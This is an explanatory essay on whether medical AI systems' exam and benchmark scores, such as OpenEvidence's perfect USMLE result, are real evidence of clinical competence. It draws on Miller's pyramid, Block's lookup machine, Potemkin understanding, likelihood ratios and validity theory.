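# Shows of skill by medical AI systems and whether they measure real competence

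## What counts as a show of skill in medicine

Developers test medical AI systems on exam questions, written patient cases and simulated consultations. A good result often persuades doctors, buyers and the press that the system could do clinical work. OpenEvidence, an American company, makes an AI search tool that answers doctors' medical questions. In 2023 it claimed a score above 90% on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), the three-step exam for a medical licence, and described this as surpassing "expert-level performance". On August 15, 2025 it announced "the first AI in history" to score 100%.

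The perfect score came from one official sample exam that anyone can download, and OpenEvidence left out every question with an image. It also overruled the official answer to a question about the antidepressant bupropion in the last step, citing the drug's label and seven independent psychiatrists who had agreed with its system. These choices are defensible, and the company disclosed them, but with the official answer key the system would have missed one question.

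In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model* (2025), OpenEvidence founder Daniel Nadler went beyond the exam score, crediting the models with "super high-grade medical reasoning" and calling their step-by-step explanations "much closer to medical intelligence". In the same interview, he agreed that a USMLE score is not the best way to evaluate the tool in a clinical context, and he was launching it as a study aid for medical students. He therefore recognized a gap between the exam and clinical practice that someone who read only the headline would probably miss.

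### Demonstration and display

The announcement is a show of skill, meaning a performance under observation that someone offers, or someone else takes, as evidence of an ability. The phrase is ordinary English, and no source found in medical education or AI evaluation uses it as a technical term. A show of skill can be a demonstration, which uses the ability, or a display, which only appears to. Suppose a medical student puts a stethoscope to a patient's chest and reports a heart murmur. This is a demonstration if she heard the murmur, but a display if she read about it in the patient's notes on her way in. The two look the same to an examiner watching from across the room, but only the demonstration is evidence that she can detect a murmur by listening.

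Performance here means what a person or system did on a particular occasion, under particular conditions. Competence means the stable ability to do a stated clinical task acceptably across the conditions in which it arises. OpenEvidence's system gave a performance when it chose an answer to one question about bupropion. The matching competence would be something like spotting which of a clinic's patients can't safely take bupropion, including those who forget to mention the relevant illness and those whose records are wrong.

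This sense of competence is close to one that medical educators already use. Ronald Epstein and colleagues defined it as the "habitual and judicious use of communication, knowledge, technical skills, clinical reasoning", among other things, in daily practice. *Comparison of electronic versus conventional assessment methods in ophthalmology residents*, which quotes the definition, adds that tests of students rarely measure this. The word "habitual" matters because a doctor's success on one case predicts little about success on the next, according to *The assessment of professional competence* (Van der Vleuten, Scheele and colleagues, 2010). An examiner therefore needs to see many cases before they can infer much about even a human candidate's competence.

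### How medicine tests people

Sun, Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, imagine a medical practice that wants to hire a junior doctor. One candidate, Dr. Alex Ivy (Dr. A.I.), has excellent USMLE results, and the practice has to find out whether Dr. A.I. is ready to start. In Britain, human graduates take the Medical Licensing Assessment, which combines a multiple-choice test of applied knowledge with a test of how they respond to scenarios of the kind that come up in practice. A candidate who did very well in the first part but never sat the second would not get onto the medical register. Whether an exam mark means the same thing for a machine as for a doctor is a further problem, one of test validity.

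The best-known account of why medicine needs more than one kind of test is George Miller's *The assessment of clinical skills/competence/performance* (1990). Miller, a medical educator, held that no single method could capture the complexity of medical practice, according to *Amending Miller's Pyramid to Include Professional Identity Formation* (2016). His pyramid has four levels, "knows", "knows how", "shows how" and "does", and each needs its own test methods. *Revisiting Miller's pyramid in medical education* (Witheridge, Ferns and Scott-Smith, 2019) lists the usual ones.

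*MedQA-CS* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the case of a 46-year-old man with chest pain and a blood pressure of 165/85. His case can illustrate all four levels.

At the lowest level, "knows", a written exam tests whether the candidate knows facts, such as the symptoms of a heart attack. At the next level, "knows how", the candidate has to apply those facts to a patient's written history and decide on the most likely diagnosis or what to do next. The format may be an essay, a case problem or a longer multiple-choice question.

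"Shows how" requires the candidate to act. The standard test is the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which candidates move through a series of timed stations. At each one they take a history, examine a patient or plan treatment while an examiner fills in a checklist. The patient is often a simulated patient, an actor who has learned the case. The candidate has to ask questions to learn that the pain woke the man from sleep and spread to his left arm, instead of being told. In Yao and colleagues' version, he also asks whether he is going to die, and the candidate must respond.

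At the top, "does", an assessor watches her at work with real patients.

Candidates get less help at each higher level of assessment. In a paper case, the writer has already picked out the facts that matter. At a station, the candidate must draw them out herself, but the case writer still knows the right answer, and the actor playing the patient will not get sicker if she misses it. On a ward at night, there may be no recorded right answer.

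Miller set the top level apart from everything beneath it. Norcini (2003), in *Work based assessment*, explains that "does" concerns what happens in practice, whereas multiple-choice papers, simulations and OSCEs are all artificial test situations and belong lower down. He draws a strict consequence: observation at work has to be routine or covert, because a doctor who knows that today is the test is back at "shows how". (Norcini's labels can confuse. He gives "knows how" the name competence and "shows how" the name performance, both narrower than the senses defined earlier.)

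The top level has its own weaknesses, which Norcini acknowledges. He calls it a "sensible but still unproved assumption" that assessments of actual practice reflect routine performance much better than tests do. An assessor who judges by patient outcomes must also account for the fact that doctors work in teams, that some patients are sicker than others, and that doctors see different mixes of cases, and she needs many patients for a fair estimate. All of this applies to an AI system whose advice passes through a doctor before it reaches anyone. Miller also did not leave a finished method for the top level. Ten Cate, Carraccio and colleagues (2021) recall in *Entrustment Decision Making* that he emphasized simulation and that workplace assessment was largely uncharted at the time.

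The OSCE is also limited because its checklists record only behaviour. A student can ask the right questions and name the right disease without having reasoned properly, and the examiner can only guess at the reasoning. Witheridge and colleagues cite a study of 65 fourth-year students in which OSCE scores did not correlate with scores for diagnostic reasoning or diagnostic accuracy. They concede that the early studies are small and come from single centres, so the exact result should be treated with caution. The problem is still clear, and medicine faced it long before anyone tested a computer on the exam.

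### Where the AI tests sit

Most of the AI systems discussed here are large language models ("models" for short), which are trained on large amounts of text, and often images, and produce text in reply to a prompt. The same prompt can produce different answers, so *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) recommends running each case repeatedly. OpenEvidence did not report the number of runs in its account of its method.

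A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. The most familiar medical benchmark is MedQA. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) reports that it has 61,097 questions from the licensing exams of the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. Papers in English mostly report results on the American part, which consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of the USMLE. The model picks an answer to each question, a program checks it against the answer key, and the score is the share of correct answers. Many of the questions open with a vignette, a short patient case written for a test, such as a five-line description of a man with chest pain that includes his blood pressure and history.

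*Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) found that 60% of the 100 most cited papers on medical models from the previous five years used public benchmarks built from medical exams, most often MedQA. It warns that these scores "implicitly suggest general clinical skills". Gong and colleagues say exam benchmarks appeal partly because doctors and administrators have known licensing exams all their careers, so they grasp what "passing USMLE" means more readily than a score on an unfamiliar test of record-keeping.

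Exam questions belong at the bottom of Miller's pyramid. Yao and colleagues place multiple-choice benchmarks mainly at "knows" and "knows how", the two lowest levels. *Didactic knowledge or Clinical Cases* (2026) divides MedQA along similar lines, counting questions from Step 1 of the American exam as tests of recall and those from Steps 2 and 3 as tests of reasoning over patient vignettes. Other common tests sit higher on the pyramid, though not as high as their names suggest. The placements in the table are rough, and those in the last four rows are a matter of judgement.

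| Test | What the model receives | What it has to produce | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, Step 1 questions | A question of medical knowledge, with options | One option | Knows |
| MedQA, Step 2 and 3 questions | A vignette, with options | One option | Knows how |
| DiagnosisArena | A case from a leading medical journal | A diagnosis | Knows how |
| HealthBench | A written conversation with a patient or a health worker | A reply, for grading against criteria that doctors wrote | Between knows how and shows how |
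| MedQA-CS | An OSCE case and the conversation so far | Questions, an examination plan, closing advice, possible diagnoses | Shows how, in writing only |
| MedAgentBench | A virtual record system with data from Stanford Hospital | Completed tasks in the records | Shows how |

MedQA-CS shows how much can be lost when researchers adapt a human test for models. Yao and colleagues built it from 44 cases for Step 2 Clinical Skills, an American exam in which candidates met actors playing patients. In the physical examination part, a human candidate had to listen to the actor's heart, whereas the model writes that it would listen for murmurs and explains why. This answer is sensible, but a student who did only that would be answering a "knows how" question.

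Most of the medical benchmarks in one review of 39 test the lower levels of Miller's scheme. Gong and colleagues classed 21 as knowledge-based, 15 as practice-based and 3 as a mixture, though the labels in their own table come to 19 and 17, which suggests that the line between the first two groups is unclear. Their practice-based group includes two written exams that belong lower on Miller's scheme, with MedQA. One is a set of 3,180 questions from the Swedish licensing exam, and the other is Medbullets, which has 308 questions in the style of USMLE Steps 2 and 3. Moving these two puts 23 of the 39 benchmarks at the lower levels by their stated totals, or 21 by the labels in their table.

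Some researchers have adapted Miller's pyramid to AI models. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities*, extend it to five levels and put multi-turn diagnostic conversations and the writing of discharge summaries at the top, under "does". This is a reasonable ranking of tasks by difficulty, but it loses the distinction Miller cared about most, because their benchmark consists of 5,000 prepared samples and a model answering them is not caring for patients. Benchmarks made from real hospital records have the same problem. The records make the questions more realistic, but the patient's care is already over, so a wrong answer cannot affect it.

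A benchmark can therefore approach the top of the pyramid but never reach it. McKinney and colleagues draw a similar line, treating benchmarks as evaluations of capability and a model's performance in its intended clinical setting as a separate question. Licensing exams sit at the bottom of the pyramid. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* (2026) describes passing or near-ceiling scores on several countries' exams and notes that such scores now do little to distinguish the leading models. A clinic therefore learns almost nothing new from another perfect score on a licensing exam.

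A clinic considering a medical AI system needs to know what makes a show of skill good evidence of competence, and what the evidence so far shows about medical models. Then it has to judge the particular system for the job it has in mind.

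## The difference between displaying competence and having it

Linguists have long distinguished what people know from what they do on a given occasion. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky defined competence as "the speaker-hearer's knowledge of his language" and performance as "the actual use of language in concrete situations". The two would match only in an ideal speaker who never forgot a word, lost concentration or made a slip. Real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, and a linguist has to work out the underlying rules from it, as a child does when learning to talk.

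Chomsky also warned that speakers can be wrong about their own knowledge. People follow rules of grammar they can't state, and they sometimes describe their own usage incorrectly. By the same reasoning, a medical model's explanation of its answer is another example of performance. It may help show how the model reached the answer, but someone still has to check it.

Clinical competence is a stricter standard than Chomsky's, which leaves out memory and attention because he wanted to describe only knowledge of a language. A doctor who knows how to dose insulin but makes arithmetic mistakes at the end of every night shift is not clinically competent, because patients need correct doses then too. In 1966, the linguist Dell Hymes made a related criticism of Chomsky and proposed "communicative competence", which covers both grammar and the knowledge of when and how to say something appropriately.

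### Comparing people with machines

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to AI, mainly to image classifiers. Critics had long pointed out that a machine can match human scores for different reasons than humans do. Firestone was more interested in the reverse case, in which a machine has the relevant ability but fails because of a superficial obstacle.

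His examples come from research on infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore showed them a puppet show in which some objects rest on a surface and others float. The babies stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised, which suggested that they do know something about gravity. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers never speak English, but that might only mean that they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers taught American Sign Language to Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee who lived with a human family. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it more certain that he lacked the ability and not just the vocal tract.

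Firestone proposes three rules for a fair comparison: put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on humans, or give each a version of the task that suits it. One of his own experiments applied the second rule. Image classifiers have to choose from a fixed list of labels, and they confidently label some patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. These labels look absurd to people, but when Firestone and a colleague gave participants a short list to choose from, participants tended to agree with the machine more often than chance would predict.

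Some failures remain after these adjustments. Firestone cites a study of nine image-classifying networks that did no better than chance, or barely better, at judging whether two shapes were the same. People find this task trivial, they and the networks chose between the same two labels, and blurred eyesight can't explain why people did better. He concludes that these networks really lacked the ability.

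*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes a bias, "anthropofabulation", in which critics score a machine against an inflated view of human ability. In medicine, the fair comparison is with the doctors who would otherwise see the patient, and it counts the diagnoses they miss.

### Four combinations

A skill may be present or absent, and a test may or may not bring it out. This gives four combinations.

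| | The skill is present | The skill is absent |
|---|---|---|
| The skill appears in the test | A student hears a heart murmur and reports it | A program with no grasp of psychiatry passes for a psychiatrist |
| The skill does not appear in the test | An experienced dentist fails a staged exam on a manikin | A student misses a murmur that she would miss in any patient |

The test misleads the examiner in two of these cells. The program in the top right is real, and the philosopher Ned Block describes it in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote it in the 1960s, and a version needs only about 200 lines of code. It searches each typed remark for key words in order of rank and sends back a stock reply, so any mention of a father brings a question about the user's father. If it finds no key word, it may bring up something the user typed earlier.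 Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private, but anyone who tried to test its abilities quickly saw through it.

Sweden's exam for dentists who trained outside the European Economic Area may be a case of the opposite error. Candidates take a theory exam, then a clinical skills exam with OSCE stations and operative work on a dental manikin, and then spend six months in supervised practice. Dalum, Christidis and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical skills examination as part of the Swedish proficiency test of dentists*, analysed the results of 181 candidates from 2018 to 2022. Older candidates were more likely to fail the skills exam. Candidates with better theory scores were less likely to fail the OSCE stations, but theory scores were not associated with results on the manikin.

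*Foreign‐Trained Dentists' Experiences of the Swedish Proficiency Test for Recognition of Dental Qualifications* (Dalum, Brodén and colleagues, 2026) interprets the age effect as a sign that experienced practitioners struggle to show their skills in a staged setting. They may struggle because they take efficient shortcuts, which a standardized marking scheme can penalize. *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) makes a similar complaint in its title, although later research found checklists about as sensitive to training as examiners' overall ratings.

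The 2026 paper draws on 486 survey responses collected after the theory exam and 190 after the skills exam, all before the candidates knew their results. Some dentists blamed the exam, complaining of unfamiliar instruments, manikins unlike real patients, simulated patients who spoke fast or in dialect, and examiners who seemed to judge them constantly. Others found the exam friendly and said they had enough time.

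This evidence suggests, but doesn't prove, that the exam failed good dentists. The 2024 analysis found an effect of age, which is only a rough guide to experience. Some older candidates may have been away from practice for years and lost some of their skill, in which case the exam was right to fail them. Language could also explain part of the result, since Sweden does not require candidates to prove their Swedish before they sit the exam, and a dentist who can't understand patients would also struggle in a real clinic. Nobody measured how well the failed candidates treat patients. To find out, Sweden would have to let some of them into supervised practice and compare their work with that of candidates who passed.

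### What would it do if the case changed?

One way to distinguish real competence from apparent competence is to ask what the system would do if the case were different. Three difficult examples show how well this test works.

A display of competence without the real thing is easiest to detect in an actor who has memorized one consultation, because a single change to the case exposes him. He plays a doctor whose patient has chest pain. He asks about the left arm, looks concerned at the right moment and orders the right tests. If the patient departs from the script and mentions that the pain comes only when he presses on his ribs, the actor can only carry on with his lines or stop.

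Clever Hans was a horse who drew crowds in Berlin in the early 1900s by answering sums with taps of his hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed he had taught Hans arithmetic, and a commission that examined the horse in 1904 found no trickery. Testing Hans with new sums didn't expose the problem, because he could answer those too. But when the psychologist Oskar Pfungst used questioners who didn't know the answer, or kept them out of the horse's sight, Hans began to fail. Questioners had been leaning forward slightly when the tapping started and straightening up when it reached the right number, without realizing it, and Hans stopped when he saw them straighten.

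Hans did have a remarkable skill, but it was reading people's posture. Von Osten was not cheating, so a presenter's sincerity doesn't guarantee that the competence on display is real. Changing the case in the obvious way may not expose the problem either, because the change has to remove whatever the performance really depends on, and the evaluator may have to guess what that is.

The last example is imaginary, and Block designed it so that changing the case would not help distinguish real competence from a display of it. It builds on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for a fixed time, say an hour, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Block asks us to imagine that programmers have written out in advance every possible hour-long conversation in which one side's replies are sensible. The machine finds a stored conversation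 that begins with whatever has been typed so far and sends the next line from it. Suppose the judge plays a patient with chest pain, then switches to a rash, then asks about a cousin's migraine. The stored conversations already include a sensible reply to each, and to anything else the judge could type within the hour.

The machine could go wrong only outside its limits, for instance after the hour is up or when a new drug comes out that the programmers didn't know about. Nobody could build it, because a conversation of just 100 words from a vocabulary of 1,000 has 10^300 possible versions. Most of these are gibberish, but even if only one in 10^100 made sense, 10^200 would remain, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Block's point was about what intelligence is, so it doesn't depend on whether the machine could be built. Any look-up system that someone could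 build would have gaps, which an evaluator could hope to find.

### Potemkin understanding

Researchers have found a gap in current language models between explaining an idea and using it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) begin by explaining why exams work on people. An exam contains only a tiny share of the questions an examiner could ask, but this is enough because people misunderstand things in a limited number of predictable ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku, so a few questions will expose it.

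"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines Potemkin understanding formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that marks every relevant example as valid (1) or invalid (0). Let g be the correct interpretation and H the set of all interpretations a human might hold. A keystone set S is a minimal set of examples such that any f in H that agrees with g on all of S must be g. A person who gets every keystone question right has therefore understood the concept. A model has Potemkin understanding if its interpretation agrees with g on all of S but differs from g elsewhere. The name refers to the Potemkin villages, facades with nothing behind them.

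Keystone questions are therefore valid for models if models can misunderstand a concept only in the ways that people can. A model that can misunderstand a concept in a way no person would may pass the whole exam without understanding the subject.

To see whether this happens, the researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They treated a correct definition as the keystone, and the models' definitions were right 94.2% of the time. For each concept that a model had defined correctly, they then set it three kinds of task:

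- In classification, the model judged whether an example fitted the concept. The failure rate was 0.55 on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is guessing, which means that a little over a quarter of the yes-or-no answers were wrong.
- In generation, it had to produce an example that met certain constraints, and it failed 40% of the time.
- In editing, it had to change an example so that it did or did not fit the concept, and it again failed 40% of the time.

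In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then recognized that they did not. It is hard to imagine a person giving all three answers.

The researchers also checked whether the models were consistently wrong or inconsistent. They asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked in a separate query whether its output was an example. The average inconsistency was 0.22 on the same scale from 0 to 1, with 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.03 for o3-mini. An inconsistent model is harder to predict than one with a stable misunderstanding, because it may handle one patient correctly and the next one wrongly.

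I wouldn't read too much into the exact rates. Mancoridis and colleagues claim that people who understand a concept wouldn't make these mistakes, but they support this with examples and report no scores from human participants. I expect people would make some errors too, particularly when deciding whether a Reddit post shows a psychological bias. None of the concepts was medical, and the models date from around 2024, so the rates can't be applied to current medical systems. The argument about exams doesn't depend on the rates, though. A medical school can infer a good deal from a student's correct definition of unstable angina because of what it knows about students, and it has no such knowledge of a new model.

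### Three views of what competence is

Clever Hans, Block's machine and the rhyming model raise the question of what a system needs, beyond good performance, to count as competent. There are three main answers.

The performance view holds that competence is just reliable performance across conditions. One argument for it is that patients and employers call a doctor competent because of what she does and what she would do in other cases. Another is that an inner difference that never affects behaviour, in any possible case, can't matter to anyone who depends on that behaviour. The philosopher Michael Dummett, whom Block quotes, argued similarly that if a robot behaved in all the ways that are essential to a speaker, we would have as much right to credit it with knowledge of the language as we would a human.

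A defender of this view doesn't have to accept every pass or fail. Block himself points out that a pass may be accidental. He also separates a disposition, which is what a system would do in response to each input, from a capacity, which is what it would do given the right internal state. For example, a surgeon under anaesthetic still has the capacity to operate, though she can't use it until she wakes.

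The main objection to judging ability by behaviour alone is Block's machine. It would give a sensible reply in every case, yet it seems to have no intelligence, since the programmers did all the thinking. This objection is strong against a theory of intelligence, by which Block means the possession of thought or reason, but weaker against a theory of competence at a task. If the machine gave every patient the right advice, a clinic could reasonably call it competent at giving advice without deciding whether it thinks.

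On the process view, competence also requires the right internal process. Block calls his version psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. He argues that two systems could match in everything they do and would do, while one works out its replies and the other only looks them up. He concludes that the difference must lie in the processing, since the look-up system isn't intelligent.

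An obvious objection is that nobody can say which process is the right one. Doctors reach a diagnosis in different ways, sometimes by recognizing a pattern at a glance and sometimes by working through a list. Block anticipates the charge of prejudice against unfamiliar minds. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and turn out to have very different psychological mechanisms, and he agrees that it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they are intelligent. He claims only that some processes, such as looking up every reply, don't qualify as intelligent. But this gives an evaluator no way to classify processes that fall between these two cases. Other critics agree that Block's machine lacks intelligence but attribute this to its behaviour rather than its internal process, comparing it to a suitor who recites love poetry that someone else is whispering to him.

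Even someone who holds the performance view benefits from knowing how a system gets its answers. Nobody can test a system in every condition, but an evaluator who knows how it gets its answers can predict what it will do in conditions she hasn't tried. Once Pfungst knew that Hans was watching the questioner, he could predict which tests the horse would fail.

The outcome view holds that only a system's effect on patients matters, because medicine exists to make patients better off and a skill that never changes what happens to them has no clinical value. Researchers can measure this effect directly by comparing patients whose care involves the system with patients whose care doesn't. Doctors already judge drugs by their effects. They prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works.

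A good outcome depends on the staff and setting as well as the AI system. Suppose a hospital tries out a triage tool whose advice is often wrong, but experienced nurses catch nearly all of its mistakes. The patients do well, and the trial reports no harm. The hospital then installs the tool in a clinic with one tired junior nurse at night, who misses the mistakes. The trial measured outcomes correctly, but it couldn't predict outcomes in the clinic, because those depended on the tool's own competence. A trial may also be too small to detect a rare and serious error.

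I think a clinic should combine these views but use the performance view as its definition of competence, because it needs a system that does the stated task acceptably across the clinic's conditions. Facts about the system's process help the clinic judge how it would perform in untested conditions, and outcomes show whether it is worth using. A competent system can still make no difference to patients, for example if doctors ignore it.

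### When a show of skill is evidence

A show of skill is good evidence of competence when a system without that competence would be unlikely to produce it. Knowing that competent systems nearly always pass a test isn't enough, because incompetent ones may nearly always pass it too.

Doctors use the same reasoning with diagnostic tests. A blood test that is positive in 95% of people with a disease sounds impressive until one learns that it is also positive in 80% of people without it. To measure the strength of the evidence, they divide the first figure by the second. The result is the likelihood ratio. For a competence test:

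likelihood ratio of a pass = share of competent systems that pass ÷ share of incompetent systems that pass

A ratio of 1 means that a pass is not evidence either way, and a higher ratio means stronger evidence. An evaluator updates her opinion by multiplying the odds she gave before the test by the ratio.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an evaluator thinks a system has a 50% chance of being competent before it takes a test. In an easy test, 95% of competent systems and 80% of incompetent ones pass. Out of 100 competent and 100 incompetent systems, 175 would pass and 95 of those would be competent, so a pass raises her estimate only to about 54%. In a harder test, 95% of competent systems still pass but only 10% of incompetent ones do. Now 95 of the 105 that pass are competent, so a pass raises her estimate to about 90%.

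| Invented test | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability of competence after a pass | Probability of competence after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: 95% of competent and 80% of incompetent systems pass | 1.2 | 54% | 20% |
| Hard: 95% of competent and 10% of incompetent systems pass | 9.5 | 90% | 5% |

The last column shows that the easy test is still useful for ruling systems out. A fail lowers the probability from 50% to 20%, a much bigger change than a pass produces. An easy exam can be a sensible minimum requirement even though passing it proves little.

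The starting probability matters too. If the evaluator thinks that only one in ten of the systems on sale is competent, a pass on the hard test raises the probability that this system is competent to only 51%. She would need further evidence of a different kind before approving it for use with patients.

More passes on the same kind of test may not add evidence of competence, because the results often aren't independent. If they were, ten passes on the easy test would raise a 50% starting probability to about 85%. Hans could have answered a thousand sums in front of a questioner who knew the answers, and the audience would have learned no more from the thousandth than from the first. Similarly, a model that passes one exam by a method that wouldn't work on real patients can probably pass ten similar exams the same way.

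Reporting only the best of several attempts weakens the evidence further. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an incompetent system has a 30% chance of passing a test on each attempt, and a competent system has a 95% chance. A single pass has a likelihood ratio of about 3.2. If the developer makes five independent attempts and reports only the best one, the incompetent system's chance of at least one pass rises to 83%, and the ratio falls to about 1.2. An evaluator should therefore ask how many attempts the developer made.

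The same account explains the result on Potemkin understanding. A correct definition is strong evidence that a person understands a concept, because few people who misunderstand it could define it correctly. It was weak evidence of understanding in the seven models, because they defined concepts correctly almost every time, including concepts they then used wrongly.

Evaluators rarely know how many incompetent systems would pass a given test. They can get some idea from stress tests, which repeat a test after removing or altering information that a competent system would need. If the score hardly changes, a system could probably pass the original test without the skill.

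## Why an exam score need not mean for a machine what it means for a doctor

A developer who cites a model's licensing exam score relies on the exam's record with human candidates. That record is good, but someone has to argue that it also applies to a model. Kane (2009) describes such an argument as a chain of inferences from a candidate's answers to her readiness to practise. If any one of those inferences is doubtful, the conclusion is doubtful too.

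On this account, validity is the degree to which evidence supports a stated interpretation and use of a test score, so an exam can't be valid in general. NABP, the association of American pharmacy boards, applies this rule to its licensing exam. The exam separates people who are competent for entry-level practice from those who are not, and NABP considers any other use of the scores invalid because no evidence supports it.

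Evidence that a test is valid for one use also doesn't show that it is valid for another, according to *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions*. An exam may be good at identifying which medical students should pass a paediatrics placement, but that doesn't justify using it to license paediatricians. It is even weaker justification for using the exam to assess software, which differs from a medical student much more than a paediatrician does.

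### From a pass to a decision

As Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, explain, Kane's chain has four inferences: scoring, generalization, extrapolation and the decision. Generalization covers two claims that can fail separately, so the full argument has five links. Suppose a clinic wants a model to suggest diagnoses and treatments from patients' notes, and the developer reports a score of 95% on a licensing exam. The clinic would have to accept that:

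1. The score correctly records how well the model answered.
2. The questions are a fair sample of the subject.
3. The model would do about as well on other questions of the same kind.
4. It would do about as well on the same medical problems in real patients.
5. A system that does this well is good enough for the clinic to use.

Scoring even a multiple-choice exam can require judgment. OpenEvidence's 100% depended on overruling one official answer. A model may also reply with three paragraphs that discuss several options, and a program then has to identify its final choice. If the model declines to answer, the developer has to decide whether to count that as an error.

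Exam boards include a few questions on each topic so that together they represent the subject. If a developer leaves some questions out, the score may no longer reflect the whole subject. OpenEvidence left out every question with an image, so its score is not evidence of how well it reads an electrocardiogram or recognizes a rash from a photograph.

The third link depends partly on reliability, which is how consistent scores are when someone repeats the test with comparable questions. Kane expects a reliability above 0.8, and preferably above 0.9, when a test decides someone's career. But a figure from human candidates may not hold for models. Cook and Hatala note that reliability varies between groups and is usually lower when the people in a group are similar, and the leading models now have very similar exam scores. The questions may also have been in a model's training data, in which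 case it would do worse on new ones. Kane also points out that even perfect reliability wouldn't be enough, since a stopped watch is completely consistent but right only twice a day.

Most of the dispute about medical models concerns the fourth link. An exam question gives the model a tidy history and a list of options, which a patient's record lacks. The model may also have picked the right option because of a cue in the question that no patient would provide.

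The last link can fail even if all the others hold. Cook and Hatala illustrate this with the blood test for prostate-specific antigen, which is reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because it leads to unnecessary biopsies and treating the cancers it finds often doesn't help the patient. In a later article, Kane states the general rule that validating an interpretation of a score does not validate a use of it.

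The kind of mistake also matters to this decision. GPT-4 passed the Japanese medical licensing exams, but *Beyond Benchmarks* notes that language models sometimes chose options that a doctor must never choose. One example was euthanasia, which is illegal in Japan, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *How psychometrics can enhance AI healthcare evaluation* (2025). If a scoring rule counts only correct answers, a model loses no more marks for recommending euthanasia than for confusing two antibiotics.

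Cook and Hatala advise evaluators to write down the assumptions behind a score, and decide which are the most doubtful, before they collect evidence. This guards against a problem Kucharski raises in *Benchmark bickering*, where he asks whether people would have dismissed the exam as unrepresentative if OpenEvidence had done badly instead of getting a perfect score. Developers shouldn't present a high score as evidence if they would have dismissed a low one.

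### Criterion, content and construct

Psychologists traditionally divided validity into three types. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates them with the Beck Depression Inventory, a multiple-choice questionnaire from the 1960s that measures the severity of depression.

A test has criterion validity if its scores predict or correlate with an outcome outside the test, called the criterion. For the questionnaire, the criterion could be a psychiatrist's diagnosis made at about the same time or a later event. One study examined whether answers to the questionnaire's item about suicide were associated with later suicide attempts and deaths.

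A test has content validity if its questions represent the whole subject. A 1982 review compared the questionnaire with the nine criteria for depression in the American diagnostic manual of the time. The questionnaire covered six of them well and two, changes in sleep and in eating, only partly. It had no question about agitation, so a patient could have that symptom without it affecting her score.

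A test has construct validity if differences in what it claims to measure explain the differences in scores. Researchers can't measure depression directly, so they check whether scores on a depression questionnaire agree with other measures of depression and don't track unrelated things. If patients who read poorly scored higher because they misunderstood the questions, the questionnaire would partly be measuring reading ability.

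Criterion, content and construct validity all apply to MedQA, a benchmark of licensing-exam questions. For criterion validity, a model's score could be compared with its accuracy on real patients. For content validity, the questions should cover the problems that doctors meet. For construct validity, differences in score should reflect differences in medical knowledge. A model that is better only at eliminating wrong options would score higher without knowing more medicine.

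In 1989 the psychologist Samuel Messick argued that these are three kinds of evidence for a single claim about what a score means. An evaluator who checks a medical exam against diagnostic accuracy has already assumed that diagnosis is a large part of competence, so even a simple correlation between the two depends on a theory of what competence is. Lee Cronbach, who had introduced construct validity with Paul Meehl in 1955, came to agree with Messick.

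Messick's framework also includes evidence about how candidates arrive at their answers and about the consequences of using the test. It leaves out "face validity", the impression that a test looks right, which Cook and Hatala compare to judging a car's speed by its colour. The fact that a licensing exam looks like a natural test for a medical model is not evidence that it measures the right thing.

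### Why the exam works for people

To get a licence, people must pass an exam, complete a course of education and usually show that they are of good character. A medical student has spent long periods with patients while experienced doctors watched and corrected her, so the written exam doesn't have to test whether she can take a history or notice that a patient is getting worse. It checks for serious gaps in her knowledge. Kane describes the competence an exam measures as necessary but not sufficient for good practice, and doesn't expect scores to predict how well someone will do in a career.

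The exam also works because human abilities tend to go together. Psychologists have known since the early twentieth century that people who do well on one mental test usually do well on others. A candidate who can work through a difficult vignette can almost certainly read a drug chart and remember what the patient told her five minutes ago. Examiners don't test these skills separately because they rarely need to.

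Doctors' licensing scores predict their patients' outcomes to some degree. Norcini and colleagues (2014), in *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care*, studied 60,958 hospitalizations for heart attack or heart failure in Pennsylvania from 2003 to 2009. The 2,525 treating doctors had all trained abroad and taken the Step 2 Clinical Knowledge exam. After adjustment for the severity of patients' illness and for differences between doctors and hospitals, each extra point on the exam was associated with a 0.2% decrease in hospital deaths. A difference of 20 points, roughly one standard deviation, corresponded to a 4% change in the risk of death.

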